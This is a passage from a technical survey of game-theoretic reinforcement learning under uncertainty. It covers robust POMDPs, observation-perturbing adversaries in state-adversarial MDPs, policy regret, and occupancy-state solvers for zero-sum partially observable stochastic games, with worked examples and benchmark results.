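for every $K$. This bound shrinks to 0 as $K$ grows, so the two values are equal. The argument doesn't show that either side has a policy that achieves the value exactly, which an equilibrium would require. It also doesn't apply to long-run average rewards, since the first $K$ steps have no effect on those.

Work in 2026 concentrated on whether these games can be solved at all. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) considers goals such as eventually reaching a target or never entering a dangerous state. It assumes that the uncertainty set is rectangular across state-action pairs and that each pair's allowed probabilities form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Nature then needs only finitely many actions, one for each corner, because randomising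 between corners can produce any other allowed probabilities.

Earlier work had turned robust POMDPs into partially observable stochastic games. Latha and colleagues also did the reverse, turning any such game into a robust POMDP, so results about either model now apply to the other. Their models use the agent-first order, but nature-first play would give the same values because the models have zero stickiness and nature's choices for different actions are independent.

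The equivalence shows how much harder partial observation makes these problems. Checking whether the agent can be certain of avoiding a dangerous state takes time proportional to the size of the model if both sides see the state, but the time can grow exponentially if the agent sees only part of the state. Whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability is undecidable under partial observation, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case.

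Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, proved a similar equivalence for rewards, which preserves the whole probability distribution of the agent's total reward, up to a constant scale. It therefore applies to planners who care about risk as well as the average. They define the value as the maxmin value, so their results don't depend on a saddle point existing.

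For discounted rewards, they report that an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as desired, but that no algorithm can always determine whether the value exceeds a given threshold. Both can be true because a close enough approximation shows which is larger only if the value and the threshold differ. If they are equal, better approximations never settle the question. For long-run average rewards, the threshold question is also undecidable under partial observation. When both sides see the state, the question is in NP ∩ coNP, so algorithms can always solve it, but nobody has found a fast general method.

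## Adversaries from 2020 that alter what the agent observes

An adversary can tamper with the agent's view of the environment, whereas nature in a robust POMDP changes the environment itself. For example, a self-driving car with a false GPS reading still moves from its true position, but it steers by the false one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, named this model the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). Each step has three parts:

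1. The adversary sees the true state $s$ and reports a state $\tilde s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, which usually contains only states similar to $s$.
2. The agent sees the report, but not $s$, and draws an action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)$.
3. The environment moves on from $s$ according to that action.

The agent commits to its policy first, and the adversary knows that policy when it chooses what the agent observes. This order of play suits a trained neural network, which an attacker can study because it no longer changes once it is in use. An ordinary POMDP can't represent such an attacker, because its observation probabilities don't depend on the policy.

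Against a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the reports. The agent's worst-case payoff from each state satisfies

$$V_\pi(s)=\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\big],$$

and repeated substitution finds it. The adversary doesn't need to randomise. Choosing the policy is harder, because the agent has to act the same way in every state that the adversary can report as $\tilde s$. If it changes its behaviour to do better in one of them, it may do worse in another.

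### No policy is best from every start

Zhang and colleagues show this with three states arranged in a ring. The agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns 1 for moving out of the first state or for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. The adversary may report any state as any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

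An agent that saw the true state would move out of the first state and then stay put, earning a payoff of 100 from any starting state. The adversary can reduce that policy's payoff to 0 by reporting the first state as the second and the other two as the first. The table compares this policy with three that ignore the reports.

| Memoryless policy | Start in first state | Start in second | Start in third |
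|---|---|---|---|
| Move if the report says "first", otherwise stay | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Always stay | $0$ | $100$ | $100$ |
| Always move | $33.7$ | $33.0$ | $33.3$ |
| Toss a fair coin each time | $50$ | $50$ | $50$ |

To get 100 from the second and third states, the agent must stay whatever report it receives, because the adversary would send any report that might make the agent move. But an agent that always stays gets nothing from the first state, where the coin toss earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best from all three states.

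The coin toss is safe because the agent acts the same way after every report. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The most that false reports can cost a policy is

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

times the largest change in its action probabilities that a false report can cause. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and the change is measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if false reports change the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

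It still suggested a practical method of penalising a network during training when small changes in its input cause large changes in its output. In tests on ten environments, from Atari games to simulated robots, this made agents considerably more robust to strong attacks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that the earlier paper gave no explicit algorithm for solving an SA-MDP, and proposes alternately training the agent and a learned adversary.

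If the starting state is fixed, a policy only has to be best from that state. In the ring, a memoryless agent that starts in the first state does best to move about one time in ten, whatever the report, for a payoff of about 60.7. The agent loses nothing by announcing this policy, because the adversary can hold the agent to the same payoff by announcing that it will always report "first", which gives the agent no information about the state.

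An agent with memory can do much better from a known start. It moves once, then stays forever, and gets the full 100 without using any report. Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory could also allow a policy that is best from every start. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, from September 2026, uses the same ring to prove that it can't.

Suppose such a policy existed. It would have to earn something from the first state when the adversary reports truthfully, so after some number of "first" reports, it must move with positive probability. If the agent instead starts in the third state and the adversary reports "first" the same number of times, the agent stays put as before and then may move. Its expected reward is therefore less than the 100 it could have had by always staying.

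### Approximate equilibria when both sides remember

If the starting probabilities are fixed and both sides can use everything they have seen and done, the order in which they announce their policies doesn't matter. For games with a finite number of steps, this follows from the theorems of von Neumann and Kuhn. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* extends the result to endless games with discounting by taking a limit of equilibria of increasingly long finite games. Both sides have optimal policies in these games because each has only finitely many options at every point.

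To compute these policies, the paper turns the SA-MDP into a POSG in which only the agent has a partial view. It splits each step in two. In the first half, the adversary chooses a report while the agent makes a dummy move. In the second half, the agent chooses an action while the adversary makes a dummy move. The paper sets the discount factor per half-step to $\sqrt\gamma$ and rescales the rewards to match, so every pair of policies has the same return as in the original process.

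The paper then adapts an algorithm that Horák and colleagues published in 2023 for games of this kind. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value for each belief about the state. It follows lines of play where the bounds are still far apart, tightens them there, and stops when they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at the starting belief. By the main theorem, the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, and the resulting policies form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone.

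The theorem requires finitely many states, actions and observations, a known starting distribution, and a discount factor below 1. The agent must also always know which actions are open to it. Finally, the search has a parameter $D$, which sets how close two beliefs must be for work on one to count for the other, and it must satisfy

$$D<\frac{(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},$$

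where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are now the highest and lowest rewards in the converted game. For $\gamma=0.999$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and rewards that span a range of 1, this means $D$ below about $2.5\times10^{-9}$. In the experiments, the search converged much faster than such a figure suggests.

The lower bound comes with a plan that specifies what to do after each action and report, and the plan's guarantee holds against any adversary. The agent can follow this plan without calculating its own belief, which it can't do during play because it doesn't know how the adversary chooses its reports.

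### What memory is worth, and to whom

The paper tests its method on a two-step game, simplified here by leaving out the options that never help. The agent first chooses up or down. Up leads to the middle or the high state with equal probability, and down leads to the low or the middle state. The adversary can report the state truthfully, or it can report low as middle, middle as high, or high as low. The agent then bets or passes. Betting wins 2 in the middle state and loses 2 in the others, while passing loses 1 in the middle state and nothing in the others.

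An adversary that remembers the agent's first move can make the reports it gives useless by always saying "high" after the agent plays up and "middle" after the agent plays down. The agent then gets 0, which it can also guarantee by always betting.

An adversary that sees only the current state has to treat the middle state the same way after either move. It does best to report middle as "middle" half the time and as "high" otherwise, low as "middle", and high as "high". The agent can reply by going up, betting if it hears "middle" and passing if it hears "high". It hears "middle" a quarter of the time and wins 2. Another quarter of the time, it passes in the middle state and loses 1. Its expected payoff is therefore

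$$\tfrac14(2)-\tfrac14(1)=\tfrac14 .$$

The paper gives the value as $\tfrac14$ without memory and 0 with it, and concludes that an adversary with memory does more damage. However, the value $\tfrac14$ assumes that the adversary announces its reporting rule first. If the agent announces the plan just described, the adversary will report every middle state as "high", and the agent will lose at least $\tfrac12$ on average.

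In fact, a memoryless agent that announces first and randomises afresh at each decision can't guarantee more than 0. Let $\mu$ be the lower of its probabilities of betting after "middle" and after "high". The adversary can choose its reports so that the agent bets with probability $\mu$ in the middle state and at least $\mu$ in the others. The agent then gets at most

$$\tfrac12(3\mu-1)-\mu=-\tfrac12(1-\mu)\le 0 .$$

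An agent that remembers its first move can guarantee $\tfrac14$ against a memoryless adversary. The agent tosses a coin, then either goes up and bets only on "middle" or goes down and bets only on "high", so the adversary doesn't know which report will trigger a bet.

| | Agent announces first | Adversary announces first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither remembers the first move | $0$ | $\tfrac14$ |
| Only the agent remembers it | $\tfrac14$ | $\tfrac14$ |
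| Both remember it | $0$ | $0$ |

The order of announcement matters only in the first row, where the agent lacks the perfect recall that Kuhn's theorem requires.

The solver computed the value of the game with memory, which is 0, to about eight decimal places. On random games with four actions, its running time rose from 1.5 seconds for six steps to 52 seconds for eight. A ten-step game with 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds on one core of a laptop.

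The largest realistic test covered 12 decisions in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. From the game's usual start, the agent had an optimal sequence of moves that didn't depend on the screen, so false observations couldn't hurt it. To make observation matter, the researchers picked two starting positions with nearly identical screens and began each game from one of them at random. The adversary could then make one look like the other.

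The agent scored 0.857 with no adversary, about 0.759 when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. Memory helped the agent more than it helped the adversary here, because the agent could use past observations to detect false ones.

### How much error a fixed policy can tolerate

Engineers often already have a policy and want to know how inaccurate its sensors can be before it fails. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, April 2026) treats this as a two-level problem. The designer first fixes a policy with a limited number of memory states, called nodes. Nature, knowing the policy, then changes the observation probabilities to make the policy perform worse.

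Let $Z_0$ be the designer's observation model, and $\mathcal B_\delta$ the set of models in which no observation probability differs from $Z_0$ by more than $\delta$. Nature can't introduce observations that $Z_0$ rules out. If $V_Z$ is the policy's payoff under model $Z$, and $\Delta$ is the largest acceptable loss, the designer wants

$$\delta^*=\max\Big\{\delta:\;V_{Z_0}-\min_{Z\in\mathcal B_\delta}V_Z\le\Delta\Big\}.$$

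The inner level finds the worst model for a given $\delta$, and the outer level finds the largest acceptable $\delta$. Since a larger $\delta$ only gives nature more options, the worst-case loss never falls as $\delta$ rises. The outer level can therefore search by bisection.

Kraske and colleagues solve the problem for full stickiness ("sticky") and zero stickiness ("non-sticky"). They prove that a non-sticky nature needs to consider only the policy's current node, not the whole history, so it can choose separately for each node, and the calculation takes polynomial time. A sticky nature's choice at one node also applies at others, and their best method for this case may take exponential time. The non-sticky answer is never higher than the sticky one, so designers can use it as a safe estimate.

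Their example is a rover that can drive through a sandy corridor or take a longer, safe route. The sand is passable if it is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular. The rover measures grain size, then texture, and enters the corridor if the two readings indicate passable sand. Suppose the sand is actually large-grained and angular, so the rover gets stuck if it enters.

After reading "large", the rover enters only if it misreads the texture as "smooth". After misreading the size as "small", it enters if it correctly reads "angular", so a second error would keep it out. Nature therefore does best when texture errors are common after "large" and rare after "small". A non-sticky nature can set those two rates separately, but a sticky one has to choose a single error rate for both.

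Some illustrative numbers show the size of the effect. Let the safe route be worth 1 and getting stuck 0, and suppose each reading is normally right 80 per cent of the time, but nature can shift that by ten percentage points. The rover normally expects $0.8(0.8)+0.2(0.2)=0.68$. In both cases, nature makes the size reading right only 70 per cent of the time. The rover then expects

$$\text{sticky: }\;0.7(0.7)+0.3(0.3)=0.58,\qquad\text{non-sticky: }\;0.7(0.7)+0.3(0.1)=0.52 .$$

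The non-sticky nature does better because it can respond to what the rover has already read.

Kraske and colleagues also computed tolerances for three standard test problems. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors to learn which hides a tiger. In Baby, it decides when to feed a baby based on its crying, and in RockSample, a rover looks for valuable rocks. The table gives the largest error in the observation probabilities for which the policy loses no more than the stated share of its normal payoff against a non-sticky nature.

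| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | $0.0031$ | $0.0149$ | $0.0469$ |
| Baby | $0.0268$ | $0.1405$ | $0.4980$ |
| RockSample | $0.1413$ | $0.7063$ | any error |

An error of only a third of a percentage point in how well the agent hears the tiger can reduce its payoff by 5 per cent. In RockSample, even the worst observations reduced the policy's payoff by only 35 per cent, since it can still earn something without good information. Kraske and colleagues also tried at least 100,000 random sticky models for each problem, and the worst of these did as much damage as the non-sticky nature. Letting nature vary its errors therefore did no extra damage in these problems, unlike in the rover example. The largest problem they solved, a version of RockSample with 16,385 states, took about half an hour.

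These figures describe one policy, not the value of a game. If nature had to announce its errors first, the designer could choose a policy in response and would do at least as well. Over a fixed number of steps, moving second wouldn't help a designer who could choose any randomised policy with full memory, because the minimax result for robust POMDPs would then apply.

### Learning against an adversary that responds to the policy

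So far the agent has known the rules of the game. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, June 2026), the agent has to learn them over many episodes. In each episode, the agent commits to a policy, and the adversary responds to the agent's last $m$ policies, including the current one. The response follows a fixed rule, which doesn't have to minimise the agent's payoff. Both then act for $H$ steps, and each sees only its own observations.

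Learning theorists usually measure an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed policy. The ordinary definition assumes the opponent would have behaved the same way, which can mislead. In Bagwell's example of two firms, a leader that always chooses moderate output has no ordinary regret, because large output would have earned it less against the follower's usual reply. But if the leader had committed to large output, the follower would have changed its reply and the leader would have earned more.

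Policy regret takes that switch into account. Let $R(\pi)$ be the adversary's response once the agent has used policy $\pi$ for $m$ episodes in a row, and let $V^\pi(g)$ be the agent's payoff when the adversary responds with $g$. Over $T$ episodes, in which the agent uses $\pi^t$ and the adversary responds with $g^t$, the policy regret is

$$\mathrm{PR}(T)=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{\pi}\big(R(\pi)\big)-V^{\pi^t}(g^t)\Big].$$

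Bagwell's leader has a policy regret of 1 per episode if it may choose only between the two outputs.

Arora gives an algorithm whose policy regret, with high probability, is at most

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The Eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how many times a new policy can still reveal something that earlier data didn't, and $\bar\beta_T$ reflects how many models remain plausible. Regret grows roughly with the square root of $T$, so regret per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

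No algorithm can improve on this growth rate. Arora proves that some games force a regret of at least a constant times $\sqrt{d_E T}$. In the example used for the proof, the agent sees everything and the adversary always does the same thing. The agent only has to find the best of $d$ options with random rewards, so the difficulty comes only from having too little data. The best possible dependence on $H$ and $m$ is still unknown.

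The algorithm chooses the policy that would do best under the most favourable model still consistent with the data. It repeats this policy for $m-1$ episodes so that the adversary settles into its response, then collects data for a period that can double each time. If the data contradict the chosen model, it stops early and chooses again. Without this check, the agent could keep a bad policy for a large share of all the episodes.

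The upper bound depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary's memory must be limited, or at least fade at a steady rate. Otherwise it could hold one early choice against the agent forever.
- A small change in the agent's policy, as the adversary would perceive it, may cause only a small change in the response.
- A short run of the agent's observations must be enough to tell different models of the environment apart.
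- The true model must be among those the agent considers, and none of these may give any possible course of play a probability too close to zero.

The bound limits how much data the agent needs, not how much computation. Choosing the most favourable policy is intractable in general.

If the adversary always gave the worst reply for the agent, the benchmark in the definition of policy regret would be the maxmin value. With perfect recall and every randomised policy allowed, it then wouldn't matter which side announced its policy first. But such an adversary generally violates the second assumption of Arora's theorem. In matching pennies, its best reply switches from tails to heads when the agent's probability of heads passes one half, even by a tiny amount. The theorem therefore covers adversaries whose replies change gradually, and for them the order can matter, as it does for Bagwell's leader.

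## Algorithms from 2023 to 2026: solving simultaneous games one player at a time

The solver for false observations worked because only the agent had a partial view. In a general POSG, both players act simultaneously, and each remembers a private history of its own actions and observations. If the game lasts a fixed number of steps, the minimax theorem guarantees that it has a value, but computing that value is slow. A method from 2026 speeds this up by fixing one player's behaviour before the other's. This order exists only inside the computation, and the players still move simultaneously.

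### Why simultaneous moves are costly

Linear programming solves such a game in time polynomial in the size of its tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each player has two actions and two possible observations, every step multiplies the number of joint histories by 16, so there are about a trillion after ten steps.

Dynamic programming, the standard tool for MDPs and POMDPs, works backwards from the last step using a state that summarises the past. In a POSG, that state is hard to define. A player's own history isn't enough, because the player's best action also depends on what the opponent has seen and how it behaves. The player also can't choose an action for each history separately. The opponent doesn't know which history the player has, so its reply depends on what the player would do after each possible history.

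The natural choice at each step is therefore a decision rule, which maps every private history to a distribution over actions. In the example, a player has $4^t$ possible histories after $t$ steps, and a pure decision rule assigns one of two actions to each. That gives 2 pure rules at the first step, 16 at the second, 65,536 at the third and more than $10^{19}$ at the fourth. When both players choose at once, each step is a table like the one for Morra, with a row for each of the agent's pure rules and a column for each of the adversary's.

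### Occupancy states

The summary that makes dynamic programming possible is the occupancy state. It is the probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' private histories, given the decision rules they have used so far. If $x$ is the current occupancy state and the players use rules $d_1$ and $d_2$, the next one is

$$x'\big(s',(h_1,a_1,z_1),(h_2,a_2,z_2)\big)=\sum_s x(s,h_1,h_2)\,d_1(a_1\mid h_1)\,d_2(a_2\mid h_2)\,p(s',z_1,z_2\mid s,a_1,a_2),$$

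where $h_i$, $a_i$ and $z_i$ are a player's history, action and new observation, with 1 for the agent and 2 for the adversary.

Neither player can work out the occupancy state during play, because it depends on the other's rules. The planner, meaning the program that solves the game in advance, can do so because it chooses the rules for both sides. From its point of view nothing is random, since the distribution already includes every chance event. The value then satisfies

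$$V(x)=\max_{d_1}\min_{d_2}\big[\rho(x,d_1,d_2)+\gamma V(x')\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the expected reward at this step.

Wiggers and coauthors studied zero-sum games in this form in 2016, assuming that the players' past strategies were public. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) dropped that assumption and gave the first algorithm of this type that provably comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the value in finite time. Like the solver for false observations, HSVI (heuristic search value iteration) narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound on the value.

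The bounds rely on the shape of the value function. If the adversary's future strategy is fixed, the agent faces a separate POMDP at each of its private histories, and its best overall payoff is the average of its best payoffs at those histories, weighted by their probabilities. The adversary picks the strategy that minimizes this average, so the value is a minimum of linear functions of these probabilities, provided that what each history implies about the adversary stays the same. Delage and colleagues added continuity results, so that a bound computed at one occupancy state also limits the value at others.

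Each update still requires a lot of computation, because the linear program in HSVI has a constraint for every pure decision rule of the adversary. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, removed those constraints. Their method stores payoff vectors from earlier updates and considers only those when computing the worst case. However, the number of stored vectors keeps growing, and each update solves one large linear program that involves all of them.

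### Fixing one decision rule at a time

Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs*, split each update in two:

1. The planner starts from an occupancy state $x_1(s,h_1,h_2)$ and fixes the agent's decision rule $d_1$.
2. It computes an intermediate occupancy state $x_2$, which also covers the agent's action $a_1$. Each probability in $x_2$ is the matching one from $x_1$ multiplied by the chance that $d_1$ picks $a_1$ after $h_1$. No reward arrives and no discounting applies, since no time has passed in the game.
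3. The planner fixes the adversary's decision rule $d_2$ in response to $x_2$. The reward arrives, the environment moves on, and the result is the next ordinary occupancy state.

The corresponding values are

$$V(x_1)=\max_{d_1}V(x_2),\qquad V(x_2)=\min_{d_2}\big[\rho(x_2,d_2)+\gamma V(x_1')\big],$$

where $x_1'$ is the occupancy state at the start of the next step. Substituting the second equation into the first gives back the original one.

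Treating the adversary as the second mover gives it no advantage, because $d_2$ may depend only on the adversary's own history $h_2$. The intermediate state contains the probabilities of the agent's actions, never an action that the agent has drawn.

In matching pennies, for example, the agent loses if the coins match. If the planner fixes a fair toss for the agent, $x_2$ puts probability $\tfrac12$ on each side, and the agent's expected payoff is 0 whatever the adversary plays. If the planner fixes heads, $x_2$ puts probability 1 on heads, the adversary replies with heads, and the agent gets $-1$. The planner compares these payoffs and keeps the fair toss, so the value is 0.

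Had the adversary been replying to the drawn coin, the fair toss would also have been worth $-1$. With $u(a_1,a_2)$ for the agent's payoff, the two calculations are

$$\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}d_1(a_1)\,u(a_1,a_2)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{a_1}d_1(a_1)\min_{a_2}u(a_1,a_2)=-1 .$$

The sequential method uses the first.

A game with several steps raises another doubt. When the planner reaches the second step, it picks the agent's new rule knowing which rule the adversary used at the first, and a real agent wouldn't know that. The value survives this too. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the rules for the first of two steps, and $d_1'$ and $d_2'$ the rules for the second. Then

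$$\max_{d_1}\min_{d_2}\max_{d_1'}\min_{d_2'}u\;=\;\max_{d_1}\min_{d_2}\min_{d_2'}\max_{d_1'}u\;=\;\max_{d_1}\max_{d_1'}\min_{d_2}\min_{d_2'}u .$$

The first equality holds because fixing both opening rules leaves a finite zero-sum game with perfect recall, so we can swap the last max and min. The second holds because fixing only $d_1$ leaves another such game, in which the adversary chooses both of its rules and the agent chooses its second. The final expression is the maxmin value of the whole game, where the agent commits to all of its rules first.

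### The two linear programs

The split saves work because, once the agent's rule is fixed, the adversary can choose the best action for each of its histories separately. With 16 histories and two actions, it compares two options 16 times instead of searching through 65,536 decision rules.

To use this, the planner stores payoff vectors in bundles. Each bundle $\Gamma$ belongs to one future plan of the agent. Each vector $\alpha$ in it corresponds to one way the adversary might continue, and lists the agent's payoff for every combination of hidden state, agent's history and agent's action. The value at an intermediate occupancy state is then

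$$V(x_2)=\max_{\Gamma}\;\sum_{h_2}\;\min_{\alpha\in\Gamma}\;\sum_{s,h_1,a_1}x_2(s,h_1,h_2,a_1)\,\alpha(s,h_1,a_1).$$

The agent picks the best bundle, and the adversary picks the worst vector in it separately for each of its histories.

The first linear program finds the agent's decision rule. The probabilities in $x_2$ are linear in $d_1$, so for any one bundle the best rule solves a linear program with one constraint for each pair of an adversary's history and a stored vector. The planner solves this program for every bundle and keeps the best result. In matching pennies there is one bundle with two vectors, for a reply of heads and a reply of tails. If the agent plays heads with probability $p$, the program is

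$$\text{maximise } w\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\le 1-2p,\quad w\le 2p-1,$$

and the solution is $p=\tfrac12$, $w=0$.

The second program handles the adversary's half of the step. The adversary wants to minimise the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and that value is the best of the bundles stored for the next step. Equivalently, the agent chooses odds $\lambda$ over those bundles while the adversary chooses $d_2$. The payoff is linear in each side's choice, so it doesn't matter which of them commits first, and the program solves the agent's side:

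$$\max_{\lambda}\;\sum_{h_2}\;\min_{a_2}\;\sum_{\Gamma'}\lambda(\Gamma')\,c_{\Gamma'}(h_2,a_2).$$

Here $c_{\Gamma'}(h_2,a_2)$ is the contribution to the agent's payoff when the adversary takes action $a_2$ after history $h_2$ and the agent continues with the plan behind $\Gamma'$. The solution gives the first program a new bundle to use.

These updates are part of point-based value iteration (PBVI), which samples occupancy states by simulating play forwards. It then sweeps backwards from the last step, solving the two programs at each sampled state and storing the results. Adding a bundle can only raise the planner's estimate of the value. The planner discards bundles that aren't the best at any sampled state.

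The update that Escudie and colleagues describe as polynomial is polynomial only in the number of histories and stored vectors, and the number of histories can still grow exponentially with the length of the game. By their count, the second program has as many constraints, up to a constant factor, as the single program in the 2025 method. The gain, which they call "structural rather than foundational", comes from separating the search for the agent's rule from the adversary's actions and observations, which the older program handled together.

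### From a value to a safe strategy

The planner's rules give the right value but may be bad strategies. In matching pennies, once the agent's fair toss is fixed, "always heads" is as good a reply as any other. But an adversary who played that way would lose 1 every time to an agent that noticed and switched to tails, so the strategy's exploitability is 1, the worst possible. A fair toss is also a best reply and has an exploitability of 0, but the second half of the update doesn't favour it over "always heads".

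Delage and colleagues use this example, with the coins in the same order, to explain the difference between a strategy that is optimal in the rest of a game and one that is optimal in the whole game. The later choice may not account for the opponent having acted differently earlier. The agent has the same problem from its second step onwards, because the planner chooses the agent's later rules as replies to particular earlier rules of the adversary.

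HSVI deals with this by tracking the strategies behind its bounds. Escudie and colleagues (2025) call this bookkeeping ad hoc and propose that each player instead keep an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state consistent with that player's own past rules, whatever the opponent has done. A player can update this set knowing only its own rules, and the true occupancy state is the only one in both players' sets.

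At step $t$, the value of an occupancy set $X$ to the agent is

$$V_1(X)=\min_{x\in X}\big[g(x)+\gamma^t V(x)\big],$$

where $g(x)$ is the expected reward the agent has already collected. For the adversary, the minimum becomes a maximum. Including past rewards matters for the reason that Ponssard's poker game illustrated. An opponent whose earlier deviation makes the present position look dangerous may already have paid for it.

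In matching pennies, the adversary's set contains one occupancy state for each probability $p$ with which the agent might have played heads. If the adversary plays heads with probability $y$, the agent's payoff is $-(2p-1)(2y-1)$. The adversary's worst case over $p$ is an agent payoff of $|2y-1|$, so it should choose $y=\tfrac12$ to minimize this. Using the whole set therefore leads the adversary to a fair toss, while using a single occupancy state does not.

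Escudie and colleagues prove that the game played over occupancy sets is a lossless version of the original. Every pair of strategies has the same payoff in both games, equilibria in one correspond to equilibria in the other, and neither player gains any information. The sets are too large to work with directly, so the planner computes values with ordinary occupancy states and uses the sets only to extract strategies. The 2026 sequential method does the same, using two linear programs to compute the value faster and the 2025 procedure to extract strategies.

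The 2025 paper also bounds the exploitability of the agent's strategy. In a game of $N$ steps with rewards of at most $m$ in absolute value, the bound can be written as

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;4m\delta\,\big(1+2\gamma+3\gamma^2+\dots+N\gamma^{N-1}\big).$$

Each history of the adversary gives a distribution over the hidden state and the agent's history. The quantity $\delta$ is the largest distance from any reachable distribution to the nearest sampled one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With ten steps, rewards of at most 1 and almost no discounting, the bound is about $220\delta$, so guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.01 would require samples within about 0.00005 of every reachable distribution. The guarantee can also fail when the planner prunes both its vectors and its samples. The experimental figures are therefore measurements of particular strategies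 and do not follow from the bound.

### The objection to public announcements

An older approach makes the players announce their decision rules publicly, so that both can compute the same belief about the hidden state and each other's histories. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) explains that players who act earlier then have to reveal their rules to players who act later, so a solution of the game with announcements may not be a solution of the original. The paper calls this mismatch the non-correspondence problem. It doesn't arise when the players have the same payoff, because then nobody wants to take advantage of an announcement.

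For example, "always heads" is a good reply to an announced fair toss but a poor strategy when nobody announces anything. The 2023 paper adds a regularisation term to the game, which makes the solution unique. Escudie and colleagues object that the resulting strategy may still be highly exploitable in the original game. Gradually reducing the term makes the strategy less exploitable in practice, but no theorem guarantees that this reaches an exact equilibrium.

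The objection doesn't apply to the sequential planner, although it also lets the second choice depend on the first rule. The planner needs only the value of those replies, which the order of announcement doesn't change, and doesn't use the replies themselves as the adversary's strategy.

*Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) discusses the same difficulty in Kuhn poker, where the last decision requires randomisation. Suppose the agent has passed with a 2 and the adversary, who bluffs at the optimal rate, has bet. Calling and folding both lose 1 on average, so a planner that treats the bluffing rate as fixed may settle on always folding. An adversary who knew this would bluff with every 1. An agent that always opens with a pass and folds its 2s would then lose $\tfrac16$ a hand, three times the $\tfrac1{18}$ it would lose under optimal play.

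Their remedy is to have only the agent announce its decision rules. It commits to them step by step, and the adversary replies knowing all of them but not the agent's cards or the results of its randomisation. This game has the same maxmin value as the original and the same optimal strategies for the agent. To find the adversary's strategy, the planner solves a second game with the roles reversed.

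### Results on benchmark games

Escudie and colleagues compared the sequential method with the 2025 version of PBVI, HSVI and CFR+. CFR+ is a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly plays a game against itself and shifts each decision towards the actions that would have done better. Researchers used CFR+ to solve limit hold'em in 2015.

Most of the test games are adapted from cooperative problems, with the second player's reward set to the negative of the first's. In adversarial tiger and competitive tiger, each player listens for unreliable clues about which of two rooms holds a tiger and which holds a treasure, and decides when to enter one. In recycling, two robots with limited batteries each try to clean more efficiently than the other. In the broadcast game, known as MABC, two nodes share a channel that can carry only one message at a time.

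The table gives the running time in seconds, with the exploitability of the resulting strategy in brackets.

| Game and number of steps | Sequential | 2025 PBVI | CFR+ | HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger, 3 | 0.15 (0.00) | 1.1 (0.00) | 1 (0.00) | 500 (0.00) |
| Adversarial tiger, 7 | 264 (0.00) | 485 (0.02) | out of memory | timeout |
| Adversarial tiger, 10 | 287 (0.02) | 7,648 (0.05) | out of memory | timeout |
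| Adversarial tiger, 14 | 1,840 (0.18) | timeout | out of memory | timeout |
| Broadcast, 4 | 15 (0.00) | 312 (0.01) | 4 (0.00) | timeout |
| Broadcast, 10 | 1,377 (0.05) | timeout | out of memory | timeout |
| Recycling, 3 | 27 (0.00) | 5 (0.00) | 6 (0.00) | 430 (0.00) |
| Recycling, 10 | 1,616 (0.00) | 23,798 (0.05) | out of memory | timeout |
| Competitive tiger, 3 | 48 (0.02) | 45 (0.02) | 17 (0.00) | 291 (0.00) |
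| Competitive tiger, 7 | 450 (0.08) | 1,685 (0.06) | out of memory | timeout |

The clearest gains come in longer games. In adversarial tiger with ten steps, the sequential method was about 27 times as fast as the 2025 method, and its strategy was less exploitable. The value of that game is about $-1.95$, so an exploitability of 0.02 is an error of roughly 1 per cent. But the speed-up doesn't rise steadily with length. In the broadcast game it was 21-fold with four steps, 3-fold with five and 19-fold with seven.

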